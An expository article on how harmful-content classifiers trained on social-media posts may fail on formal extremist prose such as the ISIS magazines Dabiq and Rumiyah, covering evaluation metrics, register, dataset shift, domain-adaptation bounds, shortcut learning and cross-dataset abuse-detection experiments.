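# Harmful-content classifiers across registers: from social-media posts to formal magazine prose

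## Harmful-content classifiers, registers and extremist magazines

A harmful-content classifier, also called a detector, is a program that estimates whether a text belongs to a category such as hate speech, toxic language or extremist propaganda. Social-media companies use these programs to sort through far more posts than their moderators could read, and researchers use them to measure how much of this material circulates. Developers have trained most of them on short, informal posts, but harmful writing also includes manifestos, long essays and professionally designed magazines with forewords and feature articles. Whether a detector trained on posts still works on edited prose is a question that involves both statistics and linguistics, so some terms from both fields need defining first.

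### How a text classifier works

*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines classification as assigning a category to an input, which includes sorting mail and recognising faces. The old-fashioned way to classify text is with hand-written rules. Lecture slides by Ross (2025) give the example of a spam filter that reacts to the words Viagra, Sildenafil or Cialis. Such rules take a lot of work to write and maintain, and they miss any message that avoids the listed words.

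Most modern classifiers learn from examples. People label each text in a collection as harmful or harmless, following a written definition. A training program then looks for a function that maps the texts to those labels, which is how Minneker (2026) states the task in *Text Classification*. Developers hope the function will also correctly label texts that nobody has read yet.

Simpler systems score a text from its features, which are numbers such as how often each word occurs. Training gives each feature a weight, and the text's score is the weighted sum. Newer systems often start from an encoder model, a neural network already trained on a very large body of unlabelled text to capture general patterns of language. The encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers that depends on words in their context, so "shoot" is represented differently in a post about cameras than in a threat. Developers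 then fine-tune the encoder by continuing its training on the labelled examples. They can also use zero-shot classification, which means describing the categories to a large language model and asking for a label with no task-specific training.

Classifiers of all kinds usually output a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a text. The threshold need not be 0.5. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used 0.4, a value tuned for English, when labelling English web pages by kind of text.

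### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a platform tests a detector on 1,000 posts that people have already labelled. The counts are invented.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Some textbooks and courses, including Keselj's lecture slides, call this rate fallout. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%.

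F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two values. A detector that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and 10% precision, so its F1 would be only 0.18. Researchers often report macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class. The harmless class in this table has an F1 of 0.96, so the same detector looks better by macro-F1, at 0.84. It looks better still by accuracy, at 93.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%.

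Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of harmful texts in the material. If a detector with the same recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 5% screens 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 of the harmful posts but also flags 495 harmless ones. Precision drops from 64% to about 14%.

A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones, and Google's machine-learning course advises developers to choose a threshold according to which kind of error is worse. To judge a detector across all thresholds, researchers use the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, ROC AUC, equals the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1.0 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for random guessing.

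AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks texts, so it does not reveal a uniform drop in scores, which can matter in practice. If every magazine article, harmful or harmless, scored 0.3 lower than a comparable post, the AUC on the articles would not change, but a threshold that worked well on posts might flag almost none of the articles.

### Register and its neighbours

In linguistics, a register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use. *Linguistic Perspectives on Register*, a review by Goulart, Gray and colleagues, starts from the observation that people change how they speak and write depending on the situation and what they want to achieve. For example, a doctor changes register when texting a friend after dictating a referral letter.

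One tradition, associated with the linguist Michael Halliday, describes the situation by its field, tenor and mode. Field is the activity the text is part of, including its subject matter. Tenor is the relationship between the people involved. Mode is the channel and the part language plays in it, including whether the text is spoken or written, improvised or prepared. Two texts about the same terrorist attack can differ in all three. Someone who replies to a news item on Twitter is reacting to the attack, among people who can answer back, in a line typed within seconds. A propagandist who writes a magazine article about it is justifying it, on behalf of an organisation that instructs its readers, in edited prose.

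Register is easily confused with genre, style and dialect. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, calls the area a quagmire and distinguishes register, which concerns a text as language, from genre, which concerns its membership in a category that a culture recognises. The legal register, for example, appears in the genres of wills, affidavits and courtroom debates. Style is an individual's way of using language in a particular text. Dialect varies with who the user is, for instance their region or social background, rather than with what they are doing. Myntti and colleagues, however, use "register" and "genre" almost interchangeably, and note that computer scientists tend to prefer "genre".

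Topic is what a text is about. It is the related concept hardest to separate from register, because field, which is part of register, includes subject matter. People discuss football in scholarly monographs and theology in chat rooms, but a change of register usually brings some change of topic. Domain is broader than either. Machine-learning researchers use it to mean the source and kind of text in a dataset, which covers register as well as topics, authors and period. A detector may therefore do badly in a new domain because any of these has changed.

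The linguistic differences between registers are large. *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) reports a comparison of 723 American conversations, about 4 million words, with 429 academic research articles, about 3 million words. Prepositional phrases that modify a noun, as in "the loss of territory in the north", were eight times as frequent in the articles. Whether a text was a conversation or an article accounted for 94% of the variation in that feature. Adjectives in front of nouns were about three and a half times as frequent in the articles. Conversation had four times as many clauses of the type "I think that he left". In samples of 1,000 such clauses, speakers dropped the word "that" 86% of the time, newspaper writers 27% and academics 6%.

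Conversation and research articles are the two ends of a scale, and tweets and propaganda magazines both fall somewhere between them. Biber also points out that some written registers, such as email, can use the grammar of speech, so being written does not by itself place a text near the research-article end. It seems reasonable to expect posts to lean towards the conversational end and edited articles towards the informational one, but this is an inference from related registers, and the figures above do not measure it.

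### Two magazines, and what separates them from posts

The Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist organisation that held large parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, published two English-language magazines through its Al Hayat media arm. *Dabiq* ran for fifteen issues between July 2014 and July 2016 (Wignell, Tan and colleagues, *A Mixed Methods Empirical Examination of Changes in Emphasis and Style*, 2017). *Rumiyah* replaced it in September 2016 and had published thirteen English issues by September 2017 (*Women in ISIS Propaganda*, 2019). *Rumiyah* means Rome, and *Dabiq* was named after a Syrian town where a prophecy places a final battle. ISIS lost the town a few weeks after the first issue of *Rumiyah* came out.

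Both were magazines in the ordinary sense. Wignell and colleagues sorted their contents into twenty types, including forewords that resemble editorials, interviews, obituaries, military reports, advertisements and practical instructions for attacks. One series, in the form of Western newspaper comment, appeared under the name of John Cantlie, a captive British journalist who wrote under duress. *Dabiq: The Changing Shape of Jihadist Propaganda*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, also lists transcribed speeches. Even one issue therefore contains several registers, and "magazine prose" here means the edited articles that make up much of each issue.

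The most obvious difference between the magazines and posts is length. Twitter allowed 140 characters per tweet for nearly the whole life of the two magazines. Jacoby puts the fifteen issues of *Dabiq* at 942 pages and more than 400,000 words, or some 27,000 words an issue. An article can build its argument over pages, while a hostile tweet usually has to make its point in a sentence. The second issue of *Dabiq* shows Noah's Ark on the cover, and a feature article uses the story of the Flood to argue that only allegiance to ISIS can save the reader from destruction. A paragraph of that retelling, taken alone, could come from an ordinary sermon, because the harmful claim depends on an analogy that takes more than one paragraph to see.

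If Biber's contrast carries over, magazine articles also have fewer short clauses about what "I" think and "you" did than posts do, and more long noun phrases. Editing removes most slang, abbreviations and loose punctuation, but the specialised vocabulary remains. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) examined tweets written mostly in direct response to terrorist attacks and found Arabic words in Latin letters scattered through them, such as *dawla* for "the state". The magazines also use such terms, including *hijrah* (migration) and *muwahhidin* (believers in the oneness of God). A detector that relied on this vocabulary could keep some of its accuracy when moved from tweets to articles, but it could also flag a harmless essay on Islamic history.

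Magazine articles quote and cite far more than posts can. Frissen, Toguslu and colleagues (2018), in *Capitalizing on the Koran to fuel online violent radicalization*, examined 700 references to the Koran in *Dabiq*, about three for every four pages, and found verses cut short and taken out of context. Much of the wording in such passages is therefore scripture that mainstream religious writers also quote. The magazine's authors differ in which parts they select and how they use them.

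Open insults are probably rarer in the magazines than in social-media posts, though the evidence is descriptive and formal prose can still be insulting. The jihadist tweets in the 2018 study include threats against "unbelievers", who are called names such as "dogs" and "pigs". The magazines more often express hostility through doctrine or commentary. But Wignell and colleagues also describe forewords that gloat over attacks on Western countries and denounce "crusaders", and a detector trained on abusive posts might well flag those.

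### How the magazines reach readers

In late 2014, ISIS supporters ran at least 46,000 overt accounts on Twitter. Twitter then began suspending them in bulk. Because this limited what propagandists could do on social media, they put more effort into magazines. Supporters who stayed on Twitter used short-lived accounts to post links to copies stored elsewhere.

For *Daesh, Twitter and the Social Media Ecosystem*, Macdonald, Grinnell and colleagues (2019) collected tweets that mentioned *Rumiyah* within three weeks of the release of each of nine issues. They included only accounts using Twitter's English interface and kept only original posts that linked to another site. The resulting 11,520 tweets came from 1,493 accounts and contained 892 distinct outlinks. Of these, 381 led or had once led to a PDF of the magazine. When the researchers followed those 381 links, 307 were dead, 59 required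 a password or subscription, and 15 opened directly. Another 322 outlinks led to reports and summaries, largely news stories. Nine accounts that appeared to be part of a botnet produced almost a third of the tweets, so the total overstates how much people posted.

The tweet is a short post with a link, and the magazine's long prose is stored on another company's servers. The links in the dataset pointed to 244 different hosts, many of them small. A detector trained on posts could end up processing the magazine's own text if a company scans uploaded files or linked pages, or if someone pastes passages into a forum. Macdonald and colleagues did not test any detector, so their study shows how people are directed to the magazine but not how often a classifier would process its text. They report that many smaller companies rely entirely on people to find terrorist content. If one of these companies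 wanted to automate the work, it would probably start with an existing detector.

Platforms can also recognise a known file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, without analysing what the text means. Classifiers therefore matter most for new issues and for old passages reused in new documents.

Quite different people posted the same links. In an earlier analysis of these accounts, Macdonald and colleagues found that Twitter had suspended about two-thirds of them, and that nearly all the suspended ones openly sympathised with ISIS. The rest included journalists, analysts and researchers, whose posts were mostly factual or critical. Twitter's rules prohibited promoting a violent extremist group, but not citing its magazine to report on it.

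### Toxicity, hate speech and extremism

A construct is the defined property that a classifier is supposed to detect, such as promotion of a violent group. Researchers and companies build detectors for at least three constructs that outsiders easily confuse.

Toxicity concerns manner, and covers rude, abusive or threatening language that tends to drive people out of a conversation. Hate speech concerns a target, and covers attacks on people because of their religion, ethnicity or membership of another such group. Extremism concerns aims. In *A Survey on Extremism Analysis Using Natural Language Processing*, Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2021) define it as an ideological movement that opposes a society's democratic and ethical values and may use physical or verbal violence to reach its goals. They distinguish extremism from terrorism by not requiring violence. They treat hate speech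 as one of the devices extremist writers use, along with talk of war and the division of people into "us" and "them".

Toxicity, hate speech and extremism overlap, but they are not the same. A football fan's swearing at a referee is toxic, but it is neither hate speech nor extremist. A polite pamphlet claiming that an ethnic group is naturally inferior is hate speech, though a toxicity detector may give it a low score. An article that argues, with citations, that every believer has a duty to move to ISIS territory and fight can be extremist without containing any insults.

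Torregrosa and colleagues' survey defines extremism by values and goals, but it describes extremist discourse partly by style, listing aggressive and polarised language, a more negative tone and frequent plural pronouns. This description may be accurate for many extremist texts, but it would be risky as a labelling rule. Annotators who followed it could mark a calmly written extremist article as harmless, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to do the same.

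Whether a score is an error also depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. A low score for *Dabiq*'s article on the Flood may be correct for a toxicity detector but would be a miss for a detector of extremist propaganda.

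## Theory: why a rule learned on posts may not hold for magazine prose

Suppose a company has settled on one construct, promotion of violent extremism, and has trained a detector for it on labelled posts. The detector does well on further posts from the same platform. The company can use theory to identify fairly precisely what could go wrong on magazine articles, but not to predict how well the detector will do. Some of the possible faults are much easier to fix than others.

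### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Let x stand for a text and y for its label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The joint distribution P(x, y) is the probability of drawing a particular text with a particular label from some source, such as a month of English posts. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, speak of dataset shift whenever this distribution differs between training and use. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it into factors:

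P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(x) describes how often each kind of text appears, and P(y | x) is the chance that a given text counts as harmful. P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x | y) describes what harmful and harmless texts look like.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs (covariates), P(x), while the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a tweet might tell "brothers" to make *hijrah* now, while a magazine article spends six pages arguing that migration to ISIS territory is a duty. Annotators who follow one definition would mark both as promotion, even though the article differs from the tweet in its length, its grammar and most of its words. A perfect rule would still label both correctly, because the correct label for any given text has not changed. But training produces only an approximation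 fitted to the kinds of text in the training set, and little constrains its output on other kinds of text.

Researchers can sometimes test which kind of shift has lowered a classifier's accuracy. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes statistical tests for this and applies them to a model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments on online articles. The tests found evidence of a subgroup, at least 5% of the comments, on which accuracy fell by more than 5% because of covariate shift. They found no evidence that the relation between text and label had changed (p = 0.83), though this does not prove that it was stable. Comments in this subgroup dealt more with politics, society, race and identity. All the texts were online comments, so a change of topic may be enough to lower accuracy even when the register hardly changes.

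Prior shift, or label shift, is a change in prevalence (the share of texts that are harmful) while the harmful and harmless texts themselves look the same as before. For example, the company may train its detector on a collection in which one text in ten is harmful, then use it to scan magazines uploaded to a file-hosting service, where propaganda is far rarer. Prevalence can also rise, for instance if the company scans only files linked from tweets about *Rumiyah*, since many such links lead to the magazine itself.

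In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same text can get a different label. For example, annotators would label a paragraph from *Rumiyah* as promotion if someone tweeted it with approval, but as reporting if a news magazine printed it in an article on ISIS recruitment. A detector that receives only the paragraph can't distinguish the two cases.

Changing the definition also produces concept shift. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), legal, institutional and scholarly definitions of hate speech differ substantially in scope, and these differences carry over into datasets. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) had several language models screen the same 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of text for training such models, under three definitions of extremism. Google's Gemma 4 flagged 301 documents under a definition based on hostility to an out-group and 195 under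 the British government's, but only 153 under both. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the learning procedure.

A real move from posts to magazines will usually combine all three. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors of the joint distribution change, calling them "impossible to solve". That is too pessimistic if somebody can label a sample of magazine articles, because the developers can then measure the new errors and train on the new texts. Some formal prose in the original training set also helps. The move is then closer to what *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift, in which the same groups of texts appear in different proportions.

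### The Ben-David bound

Without labelled articles, the best-known theoretical result is an upper limit on the error in the new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of posts that the detector mislabels, and the target error is the share of magazine articles that it mislabels. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the developers collect more unlabelled texts.

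The divergence measures how far apart the domains are, without using the labels. Training chooses a detector from a family of rules, for example all weighted sums of word counts. Any two rules in the family disagree on some fraction of posts and some fraction of articles. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of rules, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint rule, the single rule in the family with the lowest combined error on posts and articles. If no rule in the family handles both kinds of text, λ is large, and good results on posts don't show how well a rule will do on articles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that making the two domains look more alike cannot make up for a large λ.

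The detector's error rate on articles is at most the best joint rule's error rate on articles plus the rate at which the two disagree there. Their disagreement rate on articles can exceed their disagreement rate on posts by at most half the divergence. On posts, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these three inequalities proves the bound.

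Developers can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell posts from articles, which requires no labels for harm. With samples of equal size, the estimate is 2 × (1 − the sum of its two error rates). Posts and magazine articles are easy to tell apart, often by length alone. If the second classifier misplaces 1% of each, the divergence is 1.96 and half of it is 0.98. For a detector that mislabels 6.5% of posts, the bound then puts the error on articles at no more than 104.5%, plus λ. That is true of every classifier ever built. (Strictly, this procedure gives a lower estimate of the divergence in the theorem, so the proper bound is no tighter.)

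Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, training sentiment classifiers on several product types and applying them to reviews of clothing. They did not expect the formula to give usable percentages, and for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half. The ordering was still informative, since more distant product types gave higher errors. They could also ignore λ, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same in reviews of novels and deep fryers. It is less clear that one simple rule could identify extremism in both a threat on Twitter and a theological essay. Such a rule is more likely to exist for an encoder that represents words in context than for a list of word weights, but nobody can estimate λ without labelled articles.

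A loose bound allows for failure but does not predict it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the worst case requires the true labels in the new domain to fall exactly where they hurt the classifier most, and real labels are not chosen adversarially. They instead search for a simple second rule that agrees with the classifier on the source and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. If even that rule disagrees only a little on the target, the classifier is probably safe. Across eleven image datasets, the resulting error bound held in about 99% to 100% of cases for ordinarily trained models, depending on the version. They did not test the method on text. A worrying pair of rules for posts would be "contains threats and insults" and "argues for joining a violent group", which might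 agree on most jihadist tweets but disagree on magazine articles.

A classifier can also fail when the source and target domains look similar. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a case in which source and target examples alternate along a line, so closely packed that the divergence between the domains is almost zero. All the source examples have one label and all the target examples have the other, so a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about nearly everything in the target. Covariate shift still holds, because no example occurs in both domains and so none changes its label. Six-page magazine articles don't occur among tweets either, so assuming that identical texts get identical labels tells us almost nothing about an article's label. It takes experiments, including one on jihadist manifestos, to find out whether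 a detector trained on posts does fail on formal prose.

### Shortcut learning

The bound doesn't explain why training would settle on a rule that works for posts and not for articles. One explanation is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. In a medical example closer to the problem of extremist text, a network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. If all the extremist examples in a training set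 come from a few hundred ISIS supporters and the harmless ones from random users, a text classifier can likewise learn to recognise the habits of those accounts instead of extremism.

Any cue that predicts the label reduces a model's errors in training, whether or not it is related to the construct. Geirhos and colleagues write that the most common training objective makes a network likely to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes the chance to rely on one. They give the example of BERT, a widely used encoder, which scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting words such as "not".

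In tweets about ISIS, the name used for the group is a cue almost as simple. Magdy, Darwish and Weber (2015), in *#FailedRevolutions*, collected 3.1 million Arabic tweets about ISIS from late 2014, and a native speaker judged samples of 1,000 tweets for each name. Of the tweets using the full name, "Islamic State", 93.1% supported the group. Of those using the Arabic acronym, 77.3% opposed it and only 7.5% supported it. About 1.2 million tweets in the collection used the full name and about 1.8 million used the acronym. A program that simply flagged the full name would therefore have identified supportive tweets with a precision of about 93% and a recall of about 89%. Testing it on a random tenth of the same tweets would not have revealed that it relied only on the name, because the cue works equally well there.

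In edited English prose, a rule that flags the full name "Islamic State" would catch *Dabiq*, which uses that name for the group, but it would also flag news reports and academic papers that use it routinely. Recall would look excellent, and the false positives would show up only in a test that included harmless texts about ISIS. How closely English tweets followed the Arabic pattern is a separate question.

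Other cues make a classifier miss harmful text. If the harmful posts in a training set are full of slang and insults, and the harmless ones are not, the classifier can learn to treat insults as a sign of extremism. It then gives a low score to a measured article on the duty to fight, because the article contains no insults. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2025) draw this as a causal graph in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*. In their graph, the writer's motive, the target and the style together produce the post, but the label depends on the motive and the setting, not the style. The platform influences both how people write and what counts as hateful there, so style and label are correlated in the training data, although neither causes the other. Their system, which tries to separate these factors, reached an average macro-F1 of 0.81 when moved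 between explicit and implicit hate, a 13% relative improvement over the best earlier method. However, the graph is a hypothesis, annotators have to guess the motive from the text, and all the texts were social-media posts.

Group vocabulary causes false alarms because reporters and critics need the same words as propagandists. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024) cites the post "Islamic State hacks Swedish radio station", which a keyword search would collect as extremist. Another example opposes ISIS in ISIS's own terms, arguing that armed jihad is for defence and not for establishing a caliphate. If researchers gather their "extremist" class by keyword and check only part of it, such posts enter the training set with the wrong label, and the detector learns the mistake.

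A model can confuse the topic with the construct even if it was never fine-tuned on tweets. Nikolaev and Mattheis flagged texts using language models with no task-specific training and had a second model confirm the flags. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the confirmed texts closely and classed 10 as extremist, 6 as hate speech without extremist narratives and 4 as news articles about extremism or terrorism. Thirty texts are too few for a reliable error rate, but the news articles are examples of this confusion.

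### Long texts

Even a detector that has learned the right construct can fail on long texts. Many encoders accept at most 512 tokens, the words and word fragments into which software splits a text. That is roughly 380 words in English, and fewer in a passage full of transliterated Arabic, because rare words tend to break into several tokens. Many programs cut off the rest. A tweet fits within the limit, but a 3,000-word article has about 4,000 tokens. If the program cuts it off, the detector processes only the first 13%, which may retell scripture or describe a battlefield.

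The obvious remedy is to cut the article into chunks, score each one and combine the scores. One way to combine them is to take the maximum, so that a single suspicious chunk is enough to flag the document. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and these errors are independent. For a harmless document of n chunks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

With 80 chunks this is about 55%, and with the eight chunks of the 3,000-word article it is about 8%. Eighty full chunks come to some 30,000 words, slightly more than an average issue of *Dabiq*, so a company scanning whole magazines would face the higher rate. To bring that rate down to 1%, the company would need a threshold so strict that it flagged only about one harmless chunk in 8,000, and such a threshold would miss many harmful ones.

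Errors within one document are correlated because its chunks share an author, a topic and a vocabulary. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in some documents, so for a given average rate, the formula usually overestimates the share of documents flagged. But the 1% figure may be too low for the documents that matter. If a scholarly article on jihadism has a false-alarm rate of 5% per chunk, eight independent chunks give a 34% chance of flagging it.

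Averaging the scores has the opposite weakness. Suppose a magazine has 80 chunks, of which three call for attacks and score 0.9 each, and the other 77 score 0.05. The average is (3 × 0.9 + 77 × 0.05) / 80, or about 0.08. A harmless magazine whose chunks all score 0.05 would have almost the same average, so any ordinary threshold that caught the first magazine would also raise many false alarms. Averaging works better when the harmful content is spread evenly through the text.

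One compromise is to average only the few highest scores, and another is to train a second model on the pattern of scores. Neither helps if the harm lies in the connection between chunks, as in *Dabiq*'s article on the Flood. Many newer language models can process a whole issue at once, so the text doesn't need to be cut, but the problems of shortcuts and shifts remain. The effect of chunking also depends on the documents, and researchers have measured it on web pages.

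### Precision at low prevalence

The effect of prior shift on precision follows from a formula. Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for prevalence. Out of all the texts screened, a share r × π are harmful and flagged, and a share f × (1 − π) are harmless and flagged. So

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The detector in the earlier example has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. When one text in a thousand is harmful, its precision falls to 1.6%, or about 62 false alarms for every correct flag. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.08%.

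One in a thousand is a plausible rate of extremist documents in general web text. Gemma 4 flagged, and the second model confirmed, between 150 and 217 of Nikolaev and Mattheis's 200,000 documents, depending on the definition. They treat their estimates as a lower bound because they could not count the extremist documents that the models missed. The estimates may also be too high, since only a third of the texts in the small sample that experts read were extremist in the strict sense. The true rate could be a few times higher or lower, but a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would have poor precision either way.

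The formula takes recall (r) and the false-alarm rate (f) as given. If only the prevalence changes (a pure prior shift), both rates stay the same, and the new precision can be calculated by updating the prevalence. When the register changes as well, recall may fall and false alarms may rise, so the company cannot combine the rates from its tests on posts with the prevalence of propaganda among magazines.

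### When a new threshold is enough

The company can undo some losses by choosing another threshold, most clearly in the case of prior shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues plot two classes that keep their shape while one grows from 50% to 80% of the data, and the best dividing line moves towards the class that has become rarer. If a detector's scores were accurate probabilities in training, the company can calculate the new threshold. Suppose 10% of the training texts were harmful and 1% of the new ones are. The odds that a given text is harmful then shrink by a factor of eleven, so a text that scores 0.5 now has about an 8% chance of being harmful. To flag only texts that are more likely harmful than not, the company would need to raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.92. This adjustment doesn't change the order of the texts or the ROC AUC.

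A covariate shift may also preserve the order of the scores, if formal prose lowers them all by a similar amount, or it may change the order. The table gives invented scores for three harmful and three harmless magazine articles in each case.

| | Harmful articles | Harmless articles | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores lower, order kept | 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Order lost | 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.44 |

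At the old threshold of 0.5, the detector in the first row misses all three harmful articles, and the one in the second row catches only one. With a threshold of 0.18, the first detector classifies all six articles correctly. For the second, any threshold low enough to catch all the harmful articles also flags two of the three harmless ones. The harmless article at 0.70 might be a news report that quotes threats, and the harmful one at 0.15 might be a calm sermon on the duty to fight. Fixing the second detector's errors takes different training data or a different model.

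Lowering the threshold requires some knowledge of the new register, but not necessarily examples of propaganda. A company could score a few thousand ordinary magazine articles and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. The false-positive rate for similar articles would then be about 1%, but recall would remain unknown. If the sample consisted of recipes and football reports, the company also wouldn't know how many articles about terrorism the detector would flag.

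## Experiments that move classifiers between social-media datasets

A classifier trained on one set of tweets can lose much of its accuracy when tested on another. Any loss on magazine articles has to be compared with this one, because a similar drop is weak evidence that formal prose is the problem.

### The cross-dataset matrix

Researchers measure these losses with a cross-dataset matrix. They take several labelled datasets, merge the labels into two classes such as abusive and not abusive, train one classifier on each dataset, and test every classifier on texts from all of them. Each row is a training set and each column is a test set. The diagonal holds the in-domain scores, for which the training and test texts come from the same dataset. In 2018, Karan and Šnajder compared nine datasets this way in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*. Their simple classifiers failed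 to generalise, and they found that it was important to have at least some training data from the target dataset.

*Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) reports the same kind of experiment with BERT and four sets of English tweets. Three are named after their first authors, Waseem, Davidson and Founta, and the fourth is OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset. The scores are macro-F1.

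| Trained on | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

A drop in such a table can be measured along a row, which compares one classifier's scores on different test sets, or down a column, which compares different classifiers on the same test set. The two measures can disagree. The OLID classifier scores 0.77 on OLID and 0.92 on Founta, an apparent gain of 14 points along its row, but on Founta it scores 2 points lower than the classifier trained on Founta. The column comparison is fairer because some test sets are easier than others, and it tests both classifiers on the same texts. Measured down the columns, the twelve transfers lower the score by between 2 and 41 points.

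All of these texts are English tweets, so register can explain little of that range. Missing tweets explain part of the Waseem row. The dataset's creators labelled tweets as racist, sexist or neither, but only 17 of the 1,972 racist tweets were still available when Swamy and colleagues downloaded the set. Their classifier therefore learned to find sexism, but they tested it on abuse in general.

Swamy and colleagues also noticed that a classifier trained on the Davidson set, in which 77% of the tweets are abusive, transferred fairly well, and they suggest that a larger share of abusive examples helps. That may be right, but four datasets that also differ in vocabulary and definitions aren't enough to establish it.

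### Keywords and prolific authors

Abusive posts are rare, so dataset builders seldom sample at random. Many search for words they expect to find near abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined how this affected six datasets, including Waseem's. Many tweets in Waseem's dataset discuss women as football commentators, and the words most strongly associated with its abusive class include "commentator", "football" and "announcer".

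To test whether a classifier relied on topic words, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on the Waseem tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive on manual inspection. When they deleted 25 topic words from the dataset and retrained, the in-domain F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Even 74.7 is probably too high, since they took the 25 words from an arbitrary list of the top 100.

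In the same dataset, two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier can do well by picking up the habits of three people. Arango, Pérez and Poblete tested how much this mattered in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. They reproduced two systems with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% on the Waseem tweets and found a mistake in each. One system computed its word representations from the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. The other duplicated examples of the rarer classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets.

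With these mistakes corrected, F1 fell below 80%, and on other sets of tweets it fell below 50%. When Arango and colleagues kept the original dataset but tested only on users whose tweets were absent from training, macro-F1 dropped below 44%. This last test is the most informative of the three because it changes neither the platform nor the labelling scheme. A collection of magazine articles from one editorial office could hide the same weakness.

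### Topics and definitions

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, tried to separate two causes of poor transfer. One is topic bias, where the training and test texts cover different subjects. The other is a difference in task definition, where the annotators of the two datasets were looking for different things. They fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled for toxicity, and tested it on tweets from the Founta and Waseem sets.

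Overall the transfer looked excellent, with a macro-F1 of about 0.90. But the recall depended heavily on the kind of abuse.

| Label of the tweets | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% |
| Racist (Waseem) | 35% |
| Sexist (Waseem) | 26% |

The overall score doesn't show this because 72% of the harmful tweets in the test are in the abusive category. The two Founta categories come from the same platform and collection effort, yet recall is 32 points lower for hate directed at groups than for general abuse. The classifier caught 99% to 100% of the tweets full of obscenities in every category.

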